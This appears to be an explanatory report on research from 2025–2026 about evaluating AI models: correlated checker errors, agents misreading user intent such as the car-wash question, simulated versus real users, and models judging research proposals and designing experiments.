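Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A second check flags 60% of the errors and, by mistake, 10% of the correct answers, so it flags 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones. Of the 80 answers that pass, 72, or 90%, are right. The user still has to deal with the 20 flagged answers.

In general, if a is the model's accuracy, d the share of errors that the check flags and f the share of correct answers that it flags, the accuracy of the accepted answers is

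a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − d)]

The gain shrinks if the checker shares the author's blind spots, because some errors will then look right to both. Suppose the check flags these shared errors only 10% of the time, the same rate at which it flags correct answers, but still flags 60% of the other errors.

| Share of errors in a shared blind spot | Answers flagged | Accuracy of accepted answers |
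|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 90.0% |
| A quarter | 17.5% | 87.3% |
| Half | 15% | 84.7% |
| All | 10% | 80.0% |

In the last row, the check is useless because it rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate. The user would see fewer flags than before and might wrongly conclude that the answers had improved.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' errors overlap, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a finding that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the models picked among them at random, they would agree a third of the time.

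A model from another company is therefore usually a better checker than the model that wrote the solution. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that stronger models are worse at checking their own solutions but better at checking those from other model families. But agreement between models from different companies is weak evidence of success when all of them are too optimistic. When the three models Kaddour and colleagues tested made predictions before starting, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models looked for bugs in the finished patches, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

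## Tests of whether models work out what the user wants

A model that misreads a request can do flawless work on the wrong task, and checking that work for errors won't reveal the problem. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied agents that handled customer support for an invented online shop selling computer parts. People with experience of such work wrote 150 tasks, and the agents could search and edit the shop's records. GPT-5.2 did best, completing 61% of the tasks. Weaker models mostly made basic mistakes, such as entering a customer's loyalty tier in the field for a customer number. Stronger models largely avoided these mistakes and failed mainly because they lost track of facts they already had or did not infer things that nobody had stated.

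In one task, a customer asked for the best graphics card under $900 and added, "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim." GPT-5 tried to change the name on the account. Ritchie and colleagues think the customer was only identifying herself. They base their claim about where strong models fail on reading the failed runs, and they give no counts for each kind of failure. The models are also about a year old now.

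### Three ways to miss what the user wants

A model may not ask for information it needs. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the user asks for a suitable summary of a file but wants a count of its lines. An agent that writes a paragraph about the file's contents has guessed what the user wants, when it could have found out by asking a short question.

A model may also miss a purpose that the request implies. For example, a user who wants to wash their car says the car wash is only 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The model advises walking because the distance is short. The request has no missing detail, because the user has said they want to wash the car, which means the car has to be at the car wash.

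Finally, a model may fail to use information it already has. In the computer-parts shop, the agents' standing instructions gave the date as 15 September 2025, and a user asked for orders from the last week of August 2025. Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from August 2024, then gave the year as 2025 in its reply. Asking the user would not have helped, since the agent already had the right year.

### The car-wash question

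The car-wash question spread from a Mastodon post of 15 February 2026. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the poster had tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four advised walking. Four days later, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported how each model answered over ten runs. Five chose driving every time, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 chose driving seven times, and 33 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, never did.

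In a first trial, Perplexity's Sonar gave the right answer, driving, for the wrong reason. It argued that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In ten later trials it made the same argument but chose walking every time.

A model could also answer correctly because it generally favours the more cautious option. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *The Model Says Walk* with 100 pairs of scenarios. In one version of each pair, an unstated requirement makes the more demanding option necessary. In the other, a change of a few words removes the requirement. For example, someone who is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card can walk. A model's score is the percentage of scenarios in which it chooses the demanding option when that option is necessary, minus the percentage in which it does so when it is unnecessary. A perfect model scores 100, and a model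 that always drives scores 0.

| | Demanding option chosen when necessary | Demanding option chosen when unnecessary | Difference in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 87 |

All ten models in the study more often acted on a requirement that did not apply than missed one that did. The exception was requirements that something be physically present, such as the car at the car wash, which models still often missed. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of its answers to these questions. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose driving 46% of the time.

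Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models leaned towards walking or driving. The need for the car made driving more likely at every distance, but in six of the models this effect was too small to outweigh a short distance. Those six favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

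Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found that some models notice a problem with a request but go along with it anyway. Each of their 1,145 requests contains something impossible, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, along with numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but still went along with the request in 44% of its answers. Wu and colleagues selected requests that had made a strong model fail, so these figures don't show how often models make this kind of mistake in everyday use.

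It is unclear whether the newest models still fail the original question. In an undated poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models chose walking and 12 chose driving. In another Opper poll, all six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, chose to take the car. One of the six mentioned "the AI car wash test" in its answer, so models may now be getting the question right partly because it is famous. These tests have no results for GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. Unfamiliar questions with the same structure would test those models better than the famous one.

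### Requests with a detail removed

To test whether agents notice missing information, researchers take a task with a known outcome, remove or blur a detail, and score the result against the original task. Some tests let the agent recover the detail. *LHAW* (2026), for example, provides a tool for questioning a simulated user and warns the agent that critical information may be missing. This warning makes the test easier than real use, because users don't usually say that they have left something out.

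Huang and colleagues gave no such warning. They made six altered versions of each of 48 computer tasks. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses, the software that feeds a model its context and carries out its actions. With complete requests, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs.

| What the request leaves unclear | Success when vague | Success when missing |
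|---|---|---|
| The goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| The context, such as which data to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| The rules, such as which files are off limits | 33.7% | 0% |

When the rules were missing, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, as often as with the complete request, but to pass, they still had to obey rules that nobody had told them. Agents that asked a question received no reply, so a run that sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as a failure.

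Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete request. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when rules were missing, because the agents rarely asked about rules. A missing goal is easier for an agent to notice than an unstated rule, since the request still looks complete without the rule.

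Overall, the agents asked for clarification too rarely. All of these requests were vague or incomplete, but in three of the harnesses the agents asked in about 10% of runs. In the fourth, the same five models asked in 27% of runs, so how often an agent asks depends on the harness as well as the model.

### When a question is worth asking

Asking every time would also be a mistake, because questions take up the user's time. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent has the wrong reading, a wrong reading wastes 60 minutes and a question takes 2 minutes. Going ahead without asking loses 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, so the question is well worth it. In general, if p is the chance of a wrong reading, L the loss when it is wrong and c the cost of asking, a question that settles the matter pays when

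p × L > c

If asking takes 2 minutes and a wrong reading wastes an hour, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a wrong reading is above 2/60, or about 3%. If a wrong reading wasted only 5 minutes, a 30% chance of one would mean an expected loss of 1.5 minutes, so the agent should just start. A wrong reading can also do much more harm than wasting an hour, for example when an agent sends an email that can't be unsent.

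An agent can apply this rule only if it can realistically estimate how likely it is to be wrong, but agents tend to overestimate their chances of success. If an agent estimates a 2% chance that it has misread the request, when the real chance is 30%, it will calculate an expected loss of 1.2 minutes and will not ask.

The agent can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which classifies how research agents respond to vague queries, separates this response from asking a question and from showing no sign of having noticed the problem. It takes very little effort from the user when the assumption is right, and when the assumption is wrong, the user can at least see why the agent's work was wasted.

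### Asking about the wrong thing

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents work out what a user wants, using 74 tasks on websites, such as comparing products or booking a stay. A language model played users with different backgrounds, including retired people and busy professionals. It rewrote each task in the user's words, sometimes leaving out details or adding conditions, and answered the agent's questions. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, attempted the tasks with both the original instructions and the rewritten requests. All nine did worse with the rewritten requests, meeting an average of 44.1% of a task's requirements, compared with 68.9% with the original instructions.

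The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% were about a requirement that the user had left out. If a question has a 24% chance of catching the misunderstanding in the earlier example, it saves an average of 0.24 × 18 = 4.3 minutes. That is still more than the 2 minutes the question takes, but most of the benefit is lost.

Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its completion rate on the rewritten requests hardly changed, from 43.4% to 42.1%. With the original instructions, its completion rate on tasks that involved taking an action fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user replied with conditions that were not part of the task. This drop is partly a product of the test, since a real user might actually want the conditions they add.

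Missing information alone explains only a minority of the lower scores. Li and colleagues examined the 1,230 runs that scored lower than the same model's run with the original instructions. In 17.1% of them, the agent lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent worked on what the user asked for but got something wrong. In 11.2%, it stopped because the user wanted to see a draft or finish the job personally, which the scoring counted as a failure. Each model tried each version of a task once, so some of these runs probably scored lower by chance, but chance can't explain why all nine models did worse on average.

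### Requests that arrive in pieces

Users often reveal what they want bit by bit. Someone might ask for a plan for a weekend in Rome, then mention a budget, then add that one traveller uses a wheelchair. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues imitated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and releasing them over several messages. According to the summary in *SeDT* (2026), models did systematically worse than when they received everything at once. The model has all the information by the end, so the difficulty lies in combining it. *SeDT* notes that models tend to neglect requirements that appear in the middle of the conversation.

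Reasoning training has not removed the problem. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (February 2026) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-v3.2-Thinking still did far worse when a request came in pieces than when it came all at once. The paper proposes rewriting the conversation as a single explicit instruction before the model answers.

Training aimed at the problem works better. In May, *Found in Conversation* (2026) reported a training method that could largely close the gap for this kind of conversation. The method teaches a model to wait until the request is complete, then answer as it would have if everything had come in one message. The experiments used five models, some of them small, and about 100 instructions per task. They show that developers can train this failure away, but not whether the companies behind the leading models have done so.

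Instructions can also lose their effect within a single long prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials when given a short set of instructions on how to reason. When the same instructions were part of two longer prompts, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

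### Would people misread the same requests?

A common objection to the car-wash test is that people would fail it too, and many do. Wunderlich had the polling company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% correctly chose driving, about the same as GPT-5's seven out of ten. Seven of the 53 models did better. However, people answering a quick poll may give a question little thought. The trained raters who judged the 100 pairs of scenarios chose the demanding option in 96.5% of their ratings when it was necessary. That figure somewhat overstates how well people do in general, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed. Still, more than a quarter of the people polled got the car-wash question wrong, so a single wrong answer from a model is weak evidence of a failing specific to AI. The 33 models that got it wrong all ten times are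 stronger evidence.

The reply is strongest where the request was unclear. A model can't follow a rule it hasn't been given, so the 0% success rate with missing rules is weak evidence about models' understanding. Taken literally, Sarah Kim's sentence also reads like an instruction to change her account. Ritchie and colleagues believe that a person would have understood it immediately, but they did not test this, and a careful employee might well have asked what she meant.

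The reply fails when the user did provide the information, as with the orders from August 2025. It also doesn't explain most of the points lost in *PersonaCUABench*, where agents mishandled what users had told them more often than they lacked a detail. But no human assistants attempted those tasks from the same rewritten requests, so nobody knows how much of the drop from 68.9% to 44.1% would also have occurred with people.

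### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users let researchers repeat a conversation thousands of times and change only who is asking. The researchers also know what the user wants, because they specified it. Both features help in comparing models, but a simulated user may still behave differently from a real person.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were more cooperative and gave more of their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they changed course quietly, whereas people were more likely to object. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to human users, while separate groups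 of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

Simulated users can overestimate an agent's success on some tasks and underestimate it on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks on which an agent based on GPT-4o had succeeded half the time on average with simulated users. With participants in the United States, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. But on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people, and on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8%. Chance may explain part of this last difference, since an agent with a 20% success rate fails five times in a row about a third of the time. Results also varied with the model used to simulate the user. On the full set of 115 tasks, replacing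 one Claude model with another in that role raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

An average over simulated users can also hide differences between groups of real users. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulators predicted results less accurately for the second group. Retired users fared worst of the four groups in *PersonaCUABench*, but a language model simulated them, and Li and colleagues warn against applying such differences to real populations.

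Even the human participants in these studies were acting out goals that researchers had given them. A real customer returning an order may not know the shop's rules, may want two incompatible things, or may decide what they want only after seeing the first answer. A script with a fixed correct outcome leaves out this uncertainty, whether a person or a model plays the customer.

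## Judging research proposals: models compared with expert opinion

Researchers can't specify in advance whether a research question is worth pursuing, as they can specify what a simulated user wants. If nobody pursues the question, they may never find out. Some tests, such as TasteVal and rTaste, avoid this problem by using choices that experiments can settle. For other choices, researchers have to compare models' judgements with some record of human judgement.

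Each kind of record has its own bias. Experts on a panel may share the tastes of the few institutions they come from. Conference reviewers have scored thousands of papers, but they saw the results as well as the plan. The papers a field goes on to publish show what people chose to work on, which depends partly on funding and fashion. A journal's rank reflects prestige and editors' habits as well as the quality of the ideas in it.

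### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

The most direct comparison with expert preference is Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026), a benchmark of proposals for AI safety research. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, whose models are among those tested.

They started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for the fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read these and worked out questions that could have prompted them, such as what research would help anticipate attacks that a safety test's designers had not thought of. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45 in total. For each question, Claude wrote 80 proposals, then graded them and narrowed them to three, with some human guidance. This gave 135 short proposals.

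Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

Baig and colleagues made a test from these scores by taking pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92. The proposal the researcher preferred counts as the right answer.

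The team estimates that other researchers share that preference 77% of the time. Of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5 did best with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. The average was 52%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Fable 5 is therefore barely above chance, and no other model is clearly better than guessing. Even Fable 5's score could be luck, because if 19 people each tossed a coin for every pair, the best of them would get 60% or more about half the time. Fable 5 did improve with reasoning effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, which suggests some real ability. But the ranking of the models means little. Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% when the prompt asked for its own opinion instead of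 a prediction of the researcher's.

### How filtering shapes the human figure

The researchers agreed much less before the filtering. The table shows how often they shared a preference at different stages.

| Pairs included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Same question, any confidence, before discussion | 53% |
| Same question, strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Same question, strong confidence, at least two points apart | 83% |
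| The final 92 pairs, from the same or different questions | 77% |
| The final pairs without the four most repeated proposals | 70% |

Agreement over all same-question pairs was 49% after discussion, so discussion alone did not help. It helped only where a researcher had strong confidence afterwards. The 77% therefore comes from cases where one expert had a firm opinion, and it isn't evidence that experts can reliably rank two ordinary proposals.

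The figure is also approximate. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined one person's score for one proposal with another person's score for the other. In the 50 of 92 pairs where someone else had scored both, agreement was 83%. A single researcher supplied the answer counted as correct for 38 of the 92 pairs. Applying the ten-appearance limit differently would have given figures from 70% to 82%.

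The filtering may also have made the test harder for models. Claude graded the proposals before people saw them, so it had probably removed many with weaknesses that a model can recognise. The remaining proposals would then differ in ways that models tend to miss.

### What the models gave weight to

When Fable 5 could see the questions, it fell far behind the researchers only on pairs of proposals written for the same question. It got 31% of those 18 pairs right, compared with 82% for the researchers. On the 74 pairs written for different questions, it got 69% right, fairly close to the researchers' 76%. The 69% probably overstates its accuracy a little, because it scored 61% on the same pairs when the questions were hidden.

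Both people and models had instructions not to judge a proposal by how well it answered the question, but the models did so anyway. According to an AI classifier, 42% of their explanations for same-question pairs relied on this consideration, compared with 5% for other pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points.

Baig and colleagues also asked these five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' overall choices closely followed their importance ratings (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings hardly predicted which proposals the researchers preferred (0.07 to 0.23). The models' novelty ratings predicted the researchers' preferences better (0.36 to 0.51), but the models gave novelty almost no weight in their own choices. Zyskind's models similarly failed to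 use their own assessments when they identified a question as open but made it sound as if it had already been studied.

### Approving weak plans

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower question, whether a planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. The researchers started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and kept those whose reviewers agreed that the methods were clearly sound or clearly weak. A model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. One of the weak proposals introduces a new building block for neural networks but plans to test it on only one simple image dataset.

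The benchmark contains 641 sound and 458 weak proposals. Twelve models approved 91.8% of the sound ones, but also 74.0% of the weak ones. Under a stricter prompt to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the weak proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones.

A model can approve too many proposals because it can't tell sound ones from weak ones or because it sets its standard too low. To separate these causes, the table averages the share of weak proposals the model rejects and the share of sound ones it approves. A model scores 50% if it approves everything, rejects everything or guesses.

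| Model | Weak rejected / sound approved, standard prompt | Average | Weak rejected / sound approved, strict prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% / 74.6% | 69.6% | 100% / 0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% / 97.2% | 62.7% | 72.2% / 66.4% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.7% / 98.1% | 58.9% | 76.4% / 60.4% | 68.4% |
| All 12 models | 26.0% / 91.8% | 58.9% | 80.1% / 36.2% | 58.2% |

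Across all 12 models, the strict prompt led to fewer approvals of bad proposals but more rejections of good ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash also became better at separating good proposals from bad, so their tendency to approve came partly from a low standard. GPT-5.4 had the best balance under the standard prompt but rejected every proposal under the strict one, so no single prompt works for all the models.

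The reviewers' scores are an imperfect measure of a plan's quality, because a good plan can lead to a badly executed paper. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The models approved 64.8% of the plans that these researchers considered unsound, almost the same as their 65.3% approval rate for plans that the reviewers had marked as weak.

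These judgements can also be compared with those of models given the same information. Based on the published scores, the researchers appear to have agreed with the reviewers on 260 of the 327 proposals. They rejected 191 of the 208 weak ones and approved 69 of the 119 sound ones, an average accuracy of 75% across the two groups. On the same proposals and with the standard prompt, the models averaged 59%, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 69%. The researchers were also stricter than the models.

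Models do detect gross errors. When the team paired 100 sound proposals with experiments that didn't fit their hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Models seem weaker at catching subtler flaws. The study used models from early 2026 or before, so it can't show how much newer models have improved.

### Comparing models with what researchers did next

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals written by AI models with papers that people later published. Agents based on six models could search the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, and they wrote more than 90,000 proposals in total. The papers came from the same areas and were published in 2026. Another model judged whether a proposal and a paper shared a problem, a motivation, an approach or a research plan.

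Papers on the same subject also differ from one another, so the standard for the agents is how often the 2026 papers match each other. The agents reached 26% of that level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. Writing more proposals helped little, and the agents stayed well below the human level even when they wrote as many proposals as there were papers.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models identify a field's directions more easily than its concrete approaches. For example, a 2026 paper and an AI proposal both addressed the time that some large networks spend loading experts, the many parts of the network that are loaded only when needed. The paper's method retrains the network to reuse recently loaded experts, while the proposal's method leaves the network unchanged and tries to predict which experts to load.

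The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. In machine learning systems research, Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched up to 12% of the papers on the problem and about 1% on the approach. But the papers matched one another 28% of the time on the problem and only 4% on the approach, because approaches are more specific. Relative to these human rates, Llama did about equally badly on both. A test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in one area supports the conclusion better. When its agents had assigned topics and could read each other's proposals, they covered nearly all the tasks and methods in the 2026 papers, but only about half of the combinations of task and method. They also matched hardly any more ideas than agents without that help.

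The team's own expert review casts doubt on publication as a standard of quality. Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents without knowing which were AI proposals and which were 2026 papers. The papers averaged 49 out of 100 overall and the proposals 39, and the gap was larger for expected success, where the papers averaged 71 and the proposals 50. Llama 4 Scout's proposals had matched the most published ideas but got the lowest overall rating, 22.5, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's had matched few and got the highest of the six models, 46.9. So we can't judge which model has the better ideas by how well its proposals agree with a field's later work. The comparison also favored the human papers, because researchers are less likely to publish an idea that failed. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 86% of their reviews of AI proposals, which may have influenced their ratings. Most of the six models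 were small or cheap, so stronger ones might do better.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, compared models' choices with researchers' plans for their own projects. They built 80 pairs of research directions from 19 machine-learning papers that recommend next steps. Each pair had one direction recommended in the paper and one taken from a similar paper. Eight models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, saw the project's goal and results and chose between the two directions, once in each order.

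The models chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs, where random choice would give 25%. They chose the other direction both times in 15.0% to 36.2%. Trehan and Chopra decline to call the first figure accuracy, because the other direction might be better. They are right to be cautious, because simply choosing the direction whose text is more similar to the project description would pick the authors' direction in 80% of the pairs, more than any of the models, without any judgement of what is worth doing.

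In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' direction in 61.1% of their answers. Six of them had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. The participants saw each pair in only one order. Scored the same way, the models chose the authors' direction between 55% and 76% of the time. The participants answered only 23 of the pairs, but these results don't suggest that models agree with authors less often than such people do.

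### Learning from journals' decisions

These tests mostly used general models not trained to judge research ideas. The strongest evidence that models can learn this comes from Gong, Li and Zhou's *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026). They turned published articles in eight social sciences into short pitches containing only the research question and the theory behind it. The task was to guess which of four tiers the article's journal belonged to. In management research, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members to judge the same 120 pitches.

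| Judge, in management research | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Individual experts, average | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of experts, without ties | 41.6% |
| Small model trained on 4,479 earlier pitches | 59.2% |

The small model, Qwen3-4B, easily beat both the experts and much larger models. In the other fields, which had no human panel, the best trained model's score ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Trained models were also more confident when they were right, averaging 94.6% on the tenth of the pitches where they were most confident.

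The right answers in this test are journal ranks, so the result shows that models can predict where work gets published. If journals favour fashionable theories or safe questions, a model trained on their decisions will learn to favour them too. The trained model had also seen thousands of pitches with the right answer, while the experts had to guess how the test divided journals into tiers. Some of what the models learned may be about presentation. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea, the accuracy of the small GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it had learned something that did not depend on most of the wording.

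The general models could rank pitches fairly well, despite scoring 31.1% when sorting them into tiers. When they only had to say which of two pitches came from the better journal, four of them scored 74% to 79%, compared with 84.3% for a trained version of GPT-4.1. But they drew the lines between tiers badly. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, which makes a high score impossible when the four tiers are equally common. The low standard that some models applied to experimental plans is a similar problem.

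Models also only had to rank the pairs of safety proposals, but they did very badly. A possible explanation is that journals of different rank differ in topics and theoretical style, which a model can learn from its training data. The safety proposals all came from the same model and had passed the same filters, so they offered fewer clues of this kind.

### When disagreement means bad judgement

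The 48 management experts hardly agreed with one another on the exact tier, scoring 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They agreed better on the rough order of the pitches (0.307). Gong and colleagues also cite an analysis of 48 earlier studies of peer review, which found an average agreement of 0.17.

If experts disagree this often, even a perfect judge will often disagree with them. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that each expert picks it with probability e, and that experts make their mistakes independently. Two experts then agree with probability

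e² + (1 − e)²

A judge who picks the better proposal with probability m agrees with an expert with probability

em + (1 − e)(1 − m)

For a perfect judge, m is 1 and this equals e. The table applies the formulas to three levels of agreement from the safety proposals.

| Agreement between two experts | Agreement between an expert and a perfect judge | Accuracy of a judge who agrees with an expert 60% of the time |
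|---|---|---|
| 53% (before discussion and filtering) | 62% | 91% |
| 68% (strong confidence after discussion) | 80% | 67% |
| 77% (the final 92 pairs) | 87% | 64% |

On unfiltered proposals, a judge who agreed with experts only 60% of the time could be nearly perfect. On the final 92 pairs, the same rate of agreement would mean the judge was right about 64% of the time, well below the experts' 87%. So the filtering makes the human figure look high, but it also makes a model's disagreement with the experts informative.

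The calculation fails if experts share the same mistakes, because they will then agree and still be wrong. It also assumes that one proposal is better, which may not always be true. Baig and colleagues had a model classify 129 disagreements from the researchers' discussions. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers disagreed about factual questions that an experiment might settle, such as how well a technique would work. But in 21%, they gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty, so neither was necessarily wrong.

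The models sometimes judged the same pair of proposals differently when asked again, which is a fault whichever proposal is better. In the study of next steps, reversing the order of the options changed the models' choice in 12.5% to 28.7% of the pairs. On the safety proposals, reversing the order changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated probability by an average of 24 points, and repeating the question in the same order changed it by 19. Fable 5's changed by only 4 points in either case. Neither study measured how often people change their minds about the same pair.

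## Choosing and running experiments: models compared with actual results

Carrying out a research proposal can show whether the people and models that rated it were right. Studies that do this differ in how much the model has to decide. In some it only picks between two finished ideas, while in others it gets a broad question and has to work out what evidence would answer it.

### Picking from a list of candidates

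Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, gave models the very narrow task of picking which of two published methods had scored higher on the same public benchmark. The models saw a description of each method without its results. GPT-5 picked the winner in 61.1% of the test pairs. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reached 77.1% after training on about 10,600 other pairs. Models can therefore learn this kind of judgement from past results, as a small model did with journal ranks, but the right answers here are measured scores rather than editors' decisions.

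Choosing which program to run is a useful skill for an agent that can write programs much faster than it can run them. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours for each on one GPU, the type of processor used to train AI models. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate programs but ran only one. Results were scaled so that 0 was the worst agent's score and 1 was the best published score. Choosing the candidate at random gave an average of 0.684. The average rose to 0.711 when a model chose after reading the candidates and the earlier results, and to 0.729 when it could also run small trials first.

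A hypothetical agent that could run all 15 candidates with the resources needed to run one scored 0.748. Reading alone therefore achieved about 40% of the possible gain, and reading combined with trials achieved about 70%. With either method, the agent needed about 15 hours to match what random choice achieved in 24.

### Designing experiments for a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) left the model to design the experiments itself. It measures only how well someone plans experiments and interprets the results once the problem is set, which is one part of research taste. The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they did not use. In it, the researcher selects 500 million tokens of text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that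 model predicts clean text.

The model under test describes an experiment, a separate agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code and runs it, and the model reads the report and plans the next one. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding agent, which was not told whether a person or a model had sent the instructions. The models and the experts each had 40 hours of computing on one GPU. This mostly removes differences in programming skill, so the scores reflect the choice of experiments.

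The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing a model and the best expert on that task need to reach the same score. If the expert takes all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. When the model finishes with a lower score than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score. If the model took all 40 hours to reach that score and the expert passed it after 10, the model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

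Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with an average multiplier of 2.30 and a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 (1.72) and GPT-6 Astra (1.60) also beat the experts on average, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the experts. The comparison somewhat favors the experts, because it compares each model's average over six attempts with the best human attempt.

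The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But final scores have doubled about every 15 months throughout. Opus 5.5's final score, measured from a deliberately weak starting solution, was only 14% higher than the best expert's.

The two trends are compatible because progress on these tasks slows over time. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to the score. A model that is always 0.1 ahead of the expert would reach the expert's 40-hour score in 20 hours, so a modest lead in score becomes a twofold lead in efficiency. From GPT-5 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about 19-fold while the final score little more than doubled. Which measure matters more depends on whether someone wants results sooner (the multiplier) or better results (the final score).

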